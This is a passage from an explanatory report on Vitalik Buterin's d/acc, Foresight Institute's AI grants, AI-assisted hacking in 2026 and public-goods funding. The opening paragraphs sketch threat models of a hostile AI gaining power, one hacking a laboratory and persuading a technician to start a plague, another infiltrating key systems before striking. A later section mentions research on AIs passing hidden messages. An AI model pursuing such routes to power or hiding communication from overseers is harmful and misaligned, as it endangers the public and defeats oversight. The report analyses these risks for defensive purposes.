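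The objection is weaker if the attacker needs several steps. An AI trying to cause a plague might have to break into a laboratory's computers and also persuade a technician to help. With the same figures, its chance of success would be 5 percent of 50 percent, or 2.5 percent, and strong defenses against hacking would make up for weak ones against persuasion. The dispute is therefore about whether an AI could gain power by any one of several routes or would need to combine them. Nobody knows, and it probably depends on how capable the AI is.

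Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, asked whether friendly AIs could defend people against a hostile one. They considered an AI that slowly works its way into important systems before striking, and another that attacks existing weaknesses before it is deployed. They wanted defenses in every field at once, monitoring of the AIs, and tools to help people make decisions. Even then they saw a "fundamental asymmetry", because a defensive AI has to obey the law. For example, it cannot break into a stranger's computer to repair it, but a hostile AI can break in to use it. Buterin's rule for owners of hijacked equipment would narrow that gap by giving the computer's owner a reason to repair it.

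### Computer security in 2026

In 2025 Buterin added mathematical proofs about software to his reasons for expecting better computer security. He also noted that software had become much easier to write. By late 2026 it had also become easier to attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 breach reports in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 1,600 a month, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and AI probably played a part in many of the breaches.

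The British agency also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. So the defenses mostly existed, but people had not adopted them. This weakens the case for a program that concentrates on inventing defenses and supports Buterin's proposal to make careless owners pay. It fits McCluskey's view that the main obstacles to computer security are apathy and confusion.

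Anthropic had tried to favor defenders earlier that year. In April it decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release publicly, and gave it to selected organizations to secure their software, in a program called Project Glasswing. On June 9 it launched a model of the same class for everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, so the selected organizations had about two months' head start. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, so the head start may have been less useful than it sounds.

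Anthropic's Project Glasswing applied Bostrom's principle by giving defenders access to a model before attackers could get it. It was not d/acc, because a single company decided who counted as a defender. But Anthropic could offer this head start only because it controlled the model. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, attackers and defenders get it on the same day. Many independent developers could agree to give defenders access first, but the agreement would fail if any one of them released a model early.

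## 2024–2026: Grants, events and companies after the essay

Before Buterin published his essay in November 2023, the best-documented links between Foresight's circle and Ethereum were reused code, a seminar list and a few shared acquaintances. Over the next three years, members of the two groups met in public, Foresight used Buterin's term for some of its own work, and Buterin contributed to a Foresight report. Cryptocurrency money also paid for part of Foresight's AI grants, though Protocol Labs is the only cryptocurrency company that Foresight names as a funder of its AI hubs.

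### Autumn 2024

When Duettmann began republishing *Gaming the Future* on LessWrong on October 25, 2024, she linked it to Buterin's essay and hoped the book would explain the thinking behind Foresight's AI grants. Twelve days later, she and the AI security researcher Lisa Thiergart hosted an evening event in San Francisco called "d/acc: AI Security Salon". Foresight Institute (2024) listed the speakers in its November newsletter: Caleb Parikh of the Long Term Future Fund, Sella Nevo of the think tank RAND, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research and Adam Gleave of FAR AI. All four came from organizations that study or fund AI safety, and none from an Ethereum project. Foresight had held meetings on computer security since the 1990s, so it was applying Buterin's term to a subject it already covered.

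On November 14, Niamh Peren, Foresight's chief of innovation and strategy, spoke at Devcon, the Ethereum Foundation's conference for developers, which met in Bangkok that year and devoted a day to d/acc. In an eight-minute slot, she discussed whole brain emulation, the technical route to mind uploading, and explained how Foresight's fellowships, prizes and grants support the research. Buterin had proposed uploading minds a year earlier, so the idea was not new to d/acc's followers.

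The day ended with *d/acc closing panel* (2024), a half-hour discussion between Buterin, Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado. Buterin had corresponded with Hanson since 2014 and had shown Dourado a draft of the 2023 essay, so he had reason to invite both without Foresight's help.

Juan Benet of Protocol Labs appeared with Foresight more often than anyone else that month. He joined its staff in Bangkok at an event on using blockchains to fund research and a summit on superintelligence, and in Chiang Mai at a meeting on AI and neuroscience. At the Chiang Mai meeting, Peren presented a plan for a $20 million endowment for brain emulation. Foresight was therefore looking for money as well as ideas, as Duettmann and her colleagues had advised AI safety groups to do after their 2018 workshop.

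### A d/acc scenario written at Foresight

The most substantial exchange was *AI Pathways*, a pair of scenarios that Foresight's Existential Hope program released in August 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviewing experts and collecting several rounds of comments. One scenario describes a future built on "tool AI", powerful systems that assist people but seldom act on their own, and the other describes a d/acc future. Foresight said in its announcement that d/acc was gaining followers but had often remained abstract, and that Petrini and Erkers wanted to make it concrete.

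Thirteen people contributed to the d/acc scenario, including Buterin, Glen Weyl, Kevin Owocki of Gitcoin, Molly Mackinlay of Protocol Labs and Soham Sankaran, whose company PopVax had received money from Buterin's Balvi fund. Peterson and Duettmann also contributed, so two of the book's three authors had now worked on the same document as Buterin. Foresight warned readers not to assume that any contributor endorsed the result.

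Buterin influenced Foresight more than Foresight influenced him here. He had supplied the name and the central idea almost two years earlier, and Foresight's writers worked out what a society built on them might look like. Buterin may have learned something from the interview or the drafts, but the list of names does not show what anyone suggested.

The scenario includes neighborhood power systems that sell services to the electric grid and keep running when the grid fails. A commenter on the announcement objected that batteries were still far too expensive to store several days of power. As an invented example, suppose a house uses 10 kilowatt-hours a day, and each kilowatt-hour of storage earns 10 cents each time its owner buys power cheaply and sells it for more. A 10-kilowatt-hour battery that does this daily earns $365 a year. Another 20 kilowatt-hours would keep the house running for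 two more days of a blackout, but if blackouts that long come once a year, the extra storage earns about $2. The market would pay for the first day of backup power, but someone else would have to pay for the other two. The same commenter called indoor farms under artificial light inefficient and expensive. D/acc's case for local production is weakest where large plants are much cheaper, unless people will pay extra for safety.

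Foresight also arranged for Metaculus, the forecasting site, to publish questions about milestones in both futures, and offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments. The prize was for arguments about the scenarios because nobody would know for years whose forecasts were right.

### Foresight's AI grants

Foresight Institute's grants grew quickly. They were first offered for three subjects: brain research that might produce "human-aligned software intelligence", computer security and cryptography, and simulations of many AIs interacting safely. In late 2024 the institute added the use of AI to automate research and forecasting.

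| Program | Yearly total |
|---|---|
| AI safety grants, as first announced | $1 million to $1.2 million planned |
| AI safety grants in 2024 | $1.5 million given |
| AI for Science & Safety Nodes | About $3 million planned |
| Secure AI Grant | $4.5 million to $5.5 million planned |

The largest figure comes from Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, which offers $10,000 to more than $300,000 per project. If the grant's budget does not overlap with the budget for the nodes, Foresight planned to give away about $8 million a year, roughly five times its 2024 total.

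The nodes are shared offices in San Francisco and Berlin where researchers can get grants, workspace and access to Foresight's computers. Foresight's *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin* gives their opening date as early 2026 and presents them as a response to the concentration of computing power, talent and decisions in a few places. A third node, in Cape Town, is a partnership with the Cape Institute for Safe AI. Foresight hopes that independent groups will start others, each with its own computers and governance.

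The budget limits what the nodes can do about concentration. Buterin had put DeepSeek's cost of training one leading model at about $6 million, twice what the nodes plan to give away in a year. The nodes can help people run, study and adapt published models, but they can't train competitors to the best ones. A decentralized network like this would still depend on some large company releasing its models.

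The 2026 edition of Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lists several people from the Intelligent Cooperation group as past grantees. They include Mark S. Miller and Gernot Heiser, who built much of the secure software that Foresight's book recommends, and Christian Schroeder de Witt, whose experiment on hidden messages between AIs appears in the later text of the book. Miller is also a senior fellow of the institute, so his grant is easy to criticize as money for an insider, but any funder who accepted the book's argument about security would probably consider him and Heiser.

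Most grantees have no such history. They include Dawn Song of the University of California, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and Ed Boyden's laboratory. The public list gives their names and institutions but not the size or results of their grants, so outsiders cannot compare the program's cost with what it has achieved. The latest call for proposals closed on October 31, 2026, and Foresight expected the review to take about three months, so the winners will start work in 2027.

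### How far Foresight adopted d/acc's vocabulary

Foresight used the term d/acc for the salon and the scenario but not in its descriptions of the grants. When it announced the nodes, it wrote about "a multipolar world" and AIs that "cooperate, negotiate, and align", which is the language of its own book.

Some of the grants' language moved toward d/acc. Foresight at first justified brain emulation as a way to make software with human values. In 2025 it added that the field could "improve humanity's defensive position as AI advances". Foresight also added the word "decentralized" to the section on many AIs. It made these changes after it had started using Buterin's term, but it had been writing about active shields and decentralized defense for years, so it could have chosen the same words without him.

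A comparison of subjects is more informative. The organizers in Bangkok listed six themes for their day, and Foresight's grants cover only some of them:

| Theme of the d/acc day in Bangkok | Related part of Buterin's 2023 essay | Related subject of Foresight's 2025 grants |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto security | Cyber defense | Security; private AI |
| Public epistemics, or how a society works out what is true | Information defense | Forecasting |
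| Defense against disease | Biological defense | None |
| Physical resilience | Large-scale physical defense | None |
| Decentralized AI | The argument against an AI monopoly | Decentralized and cooperative AI |
| Neurotechnology and longevity | Merging with AI | Neurotechnology; longevity |

Foresight also funds molecular nanotechnology, its original subject, which the Bangkok organizers did not list. It leaves clean air, vaccines and local supplies to others, although Buterin had spent the most money on defense against disease. Although Foresight had worked for years on longevity and brain research, the subjects in the last row, d/acc could have taken up both without its influence. Many of Zuzalu's residents had worked on life extension, and Buterin had recommended brain implants in 2023.

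### Who pays for the nodes

Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lists three companies and unnamed private donors as funders. The companies are Protocol Labs, which works in cryptocurrency, Gigafund, a venture capital firm, and 100 Plus Capital, which invests in longevity. Foresight doesn't publish how much each funder gave, so the share of cryptocurrency money is unknown.

Buterin is not among the named funders. His money might have reached Foresight indirectly through the Future of Life Institute, which still relies on his Shiba Inu gift. The Future of Life Institute lists *AI Pathways* and a Foresight course on imagining future societies among projects that envision good futures. It may have funded them, or it may only have wanted to promote them.

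Protocol Labs' support is the best evidence that Foresight's ideas matter to somebody with cryptocurrency money. Benet had praised the book and spoken about Paretotopia at a Foresight workshop before Protocol Labs appeared among the nodes' funders. The book may have persuaded him to give, or he may have had the same interests all along, since his company builds decentralized storage and the nodes promote decentralized computing.

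### Investors in defense

Entrepreneur First, an investor that recruits people before they have a company, started a program called def/acc. 80,000 Hours advertised it at the start of the 2024 interview with Buterin, and Entrepreneur First extended the application deadline for listeners. The program paid participants' living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for a co-founder and an idea. In return, Entrepreneur First received an option to invest $250,000 in their company. It then spent another 12 weeks preparing the founders to raise money from other investors, in London or San Francisco.

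This program shows Buterin's influence more directly than anything at Foresight does, because its name is a version of his term and it recruited through his interview.

Investors need companies that can charge their customers, which rules out part of d/acc. A hospital will pay for software that stops hackers because the hospital itself benefits. Cleaner air in a train station protects passengers and the people they would have infected, but the station's owner can't bill them for it. Some of the defenses Buterin considers most valuable, including vaccines whose recipes are free to copy, are also public goods. His 2025 proposal to make owners liable for hijacked equipment would create paying customers for more defenses.

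### The Ethereum Foundation's work on AI and security

The Ethereum Foundation mostly funds public goods. Its grants for the last quarter of 2025 came to $7.4 million, much of it for cryptography and for checking software by mathematical proof. Three projects in the Ethereum Foundation's list concern AI or the weaknesses that AI can exploit:

- OneSavie Lab ran a public contest for language models that find flaws in smart contracts, hoping to attract AI researchers who had never worked on cryptocurrency.
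- Chiachih Wu used language models to compare the different programs that run Ethereum. If two of them respond differently to the same input, at least one has a fault.
- WalletConnect worked on a library that lets a wallet show people what they are signing.

The last project addresses the weakness behind the Bybit theft.

In October 2026, the Foundation's decentralized AI team introduced zkAPI, a tool built by the Open Anonymity Project with the Ethereum Foundation's help. It lets people use a paid online service, such as an AI model, without telling the provider who they are. Suppose Lena wants to ask a model about an illness:

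1. She deposits $20 of credit in a program on Ethereum.
2. With each question, her computer sends a zero-knowledge proof that someone with enough credit is paying, without revealing which deposit it is.
3. The provider sees the question, and the payment system sees the spending, but neither can connect the two.

Her privacy still depends on what she writes. If she mentions her name and town, the provider knows who is ill. The tool also shows how d/acc can conflict with rules about AI, since a company that cannot identify its customers has more trouble banning a dangerous one.

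### Quadratic and deep funding

Buterin has helped develop two ways to decide by formula how much money each public goods project deserves. In quadratic funding, described earlier, many small gifts attract more matching money than a few large ones.

Suppose a fund has $10,200 to divide between a privacy tool and a trading app, and each has raised $400 in donations. A hundred people gave the tool $4 each, while four people gave the app $100 each. The formula sets the tool's ideal total at (100 × √4)², or $40,000, and the app's at (4 × √100)², or $1,600. Reaching those totals would take another $39,600 for the tool and $1,200 for the app. That is $40,800, four times what the fund has, so each project gets a quarter of its full match, which is $9,900 for the tool and $300 for the app.

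The formula treats each gift as coming from a different person. If the app's four donors opened 100 accounts and gave $4 from each, the two projects would look identical, and each would receive $5,100. This would shift $4,800 to the app without the donors giving any more money. Organizers therefore need some proof that donors are real and distinct, which is one reason Buterin cares about private proofs of identity.

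A project can also pay real people to support it. Gitcoin's 24th round used Privote for its privacy projects. Privote, a voting system that the Ethereum Foundation had funded, hides each person's vote, so someone who buys votes can't check that the sellers voted as promised.

Deep funding replaces donors with a combination of models and human judges. It suits software that the public never sees, such as a code library that hundreds of applications need. It works in four steps:

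1. Organizers list the projects and how they depend on one another.
2. Anyone may submit a model, including an AI, that estimates how much credit each project deserves.
3. Human jurors compare a few of the projects, chosen at random, and say how much more one contributed than another.
4. The organizers favor the models that best match the jurors and use them to divide the whole fund.

Suppose $90,000 is available for a cryptography library, a testing tool and a design kit. One model would split the money 60, 30 and 10 percent, and another 20, 30 and 50 percent. The jurors compare only the library and the testing tool, and decide that the library is worth twice as much. The first model's split matches that ratio, so the library gets $54,000, the testing tool $27,000 and the design kit $9,000, without anyone having to judge the design kit.

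The method saves jurors more work as the number of projects grows. A hundred projects make 4,950 possible pairs, and jurors might examine 50 of them. But the method works only if a model that is right about those pairs is also right about the others. A contestant who knew which pairs jurors would check could submit a model that was accurate on those and favored a friend's project on the rest, so the selection has to remain secret until all the models have been submitted.

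The Ethereum Foundation paid Allan Niemerg to develop the process for jurors and paid the company Seer to add a prediction market, which Gitcoin's 24th round also used. Model builders bet on the value that professional evaluators would assign to a piece of software. Hanson's idea was now part of a working system for funding public goods. Foresight had discussed prediction markets for research in 2018, but Buterin drew directly on Hanson, so that discussion is not needed to explain the idea's use here.

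Foresight uses neither method for its own grants. Its staff review proposals and send the strongest to technical advisors, as most foundations do. That may be sensible when grants are small and the recipients will share an office. It also means that Foresight's grants, unlike Ethereum's, do not test the new institutions its book recommends.

### Budgets that follow the price of ether

The Ethereum Foundation's budget depends on the price of ether, which can halve within months. According to BeInCrypto's *ETH Price Falls As Ethereum Foundation Cuts 20% Staff in Lean Reorganization* (2026), the Foundation aims to spend 15 percent of its treasury a year and gradually reduce that to 5 percent.

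Limiting annual spending to a percentage of the treasury protects a foundation's survival by passing the risk to its staff and grantees. Suppose, with invented figures, that a foundation holds 100,000 ether at $3,000 each and can spend 15 percent of its treasury a year. Its treasury is worth $300 million, so it can spend $45 million. If the price falls to $1,500, the rule allows only $22.5 million, and the foundation has to cut its work in half. If it kept spending $45 million, it would use up 30 percent of its remaining treasury in a year.

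The lower target also makes the treasury last longer. At a constant price and with no other income, a foundation that spends 15 percent of its treasury each year loses half of it in a little over four years, while one that spends 5 percent takes more than thirteen.

On June 23, 2026, the Ethereum Foundation announced that it was losing 54 people, about a fifth of its staff. *The EF's new structure* (Ethereum Foundation, 2026) attributes the change to this spending policy and to the mandate, a new statement of purpose. Co-director Hsiao-Wei Wang had resigned the day before the announcement. COIN360 reported that the Foundation would probably fund fewer large projects beyond Ethereum itself.

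The Foundation has also looked for steadier income. As Ethereum Foundation's *Organizational* records, in February it began staking about 70,000 ether, locking it up as a deposit to help run the network in exchange for a reward. If the reward were 3 percent a year, staking would bring in 2,100 ether annually, worth about $2.8 million at the early December price. That is less than half of what the Foundation gave away in the last quarter of 2025. Because the Foundation still holds the staked ether, staking doesn't protect it against a fall in price.

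Buterin has taken on some of the wider work himself, committing 16,384 ether in 2026 to open, secure hardware and software. On December 5, 2026, ether was trading at $1,333.75, down 15.9 percent in a day, according to a report on the EconoTimes site. At that price the full commitment was worth about $21.9 million, down from $26 million the day before. If he had not yet sold or spent any of it, that one-day loss was larger than the amount Foresight's nodes plan to give away in a year.

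Foresight's grantees have more protection from a crash because the institute usually pays the whole grant in one payment. It pays for longer projects in stages, and the later payments depend on its donors' continued ability to give.

### Sanctuary technology

On March 3, 2026, Buterin introduced the phrase "sanctuary technologies" for free, open-source tools that let people live, work, talk, manage their money and cooperate under outside pressure. In *Vitalik*, an article for the cryptocurrency publication Bankless, Peaster (2026) quotes Buterin's admission that Ethereum had played "a very limited role in making people's lives better" during recent conflicts and abuses of power. Buterin wanted Ethereum to help create "digital islands of stability in a chaotic era" rather than imitate Apple or Google.

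His examples were Starlink, the messaging app Signal, AI models that people run on their own computers, and Community Notes. He had already used Starlink and Community Notes as examples of defense in 2023, but the new phrase gave them a different purpose. D/acc aims for defense to win, while a sanctuary limits what the winner can take if somebody wins the larger struggle. Buterin called this reducing "the stakes of the war in heaven".

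The idea is also narrower than d/acc, since it is mainly advice to people who build Ethereum. It would not protect against an engineered plague, because an island of stability on the internet does not keep people from inhaling a pathogen. By May, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) had applied the idea to the risk of relying too much on AI. The conversation appeared on the podcast of the investment firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto had prompted the 2023 essay.

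Christopher Allen, who writes for Blockchain Commons and introduced the term "self-sovereign identity", welcomed the goal but thought Buterin's test for it was too weak. He objected that Starlink depends on one company and Signal on a phone number. Many wallets rely on Apple or Google to confirm that a device is genuine. Allen wanted systems, such as Bitcoin, whose rules are built into their mathematics so that nobody can withdraw them.

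The Ethereum Foundation's mandate (2026), published ten days after Buterin's post, comes closer to Allen's standard. The Foundation wants Ethereum to pass a "walkaway test", meaning it would keep working and developing if the Foundation and today's main programmers disappeared. The Foundation also promises to put censorship resistance, open-source code, privacy and security ahead of growth, and writes that a billion users in a centralized system would not be a success. Some people in the industry saw this as a reversal. In DL News' *Ethereum bulls clash over manifesto ‘180’ that reaffirms cypherpunk ideals*, Kydo, chief of staff at Eigen Labs, said the Foundation had been moving toward banks and business only months before.

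Under the mandate, the Foundation prefers allies in other fields who share its principles to cryptocurrency companies that do not, which would seem to favor organizations like Foresight. But the Foundation also intends to pay only for essential work that nobody else will do, and to become less important over time.

When Buterin announced the mandate, he said Ethereum's role was to enable "cooperation without coercion, domination or rugpulling". (A rugpull is a scheme whose organizers vanish with the customers' money.) This is the closest he has come to Foresight's rule of voluntary cooperation, and he wrote it after working on the same scenario as Duettmann and Peterson. But opposition to coercion is also common in the cypherpunk tradition, which he had claimed for Ethereum in 2023, so the phrase is too ordinary to trace to either source.

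In an essay reported on December 5, 2026, Buterin applied the same thinking to AI companies. He was answering the writer Scott Alexander, who wanted safety-minded researchers to stay at the leading laboratories and strengthen the laboratories' position. Buterin criticized a strategy called Plan C, in which a supposedly safe company gains a decisive lead, stops its rivals worldwide, privately works out how to control AI and shares the benefits afterward. He objected that several companies might adopt the plan, and each would then see the others as the danger. He also doubted that people outside the company's home country would have any enforceable claim to the benefits.

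EconoTimes summarizes his alternative as public access to models, many separate defenses, cryptographic checks and international oversight. His warning about rival plans resembles the Hobbesian trap that Foresight saw in building an active shield. Public access to models also creates a difficulty that Foresight did not face, because a published model is available to every attacker at once, while a half-built shield is dangerous mainly in the hands of the few countries able to build one.
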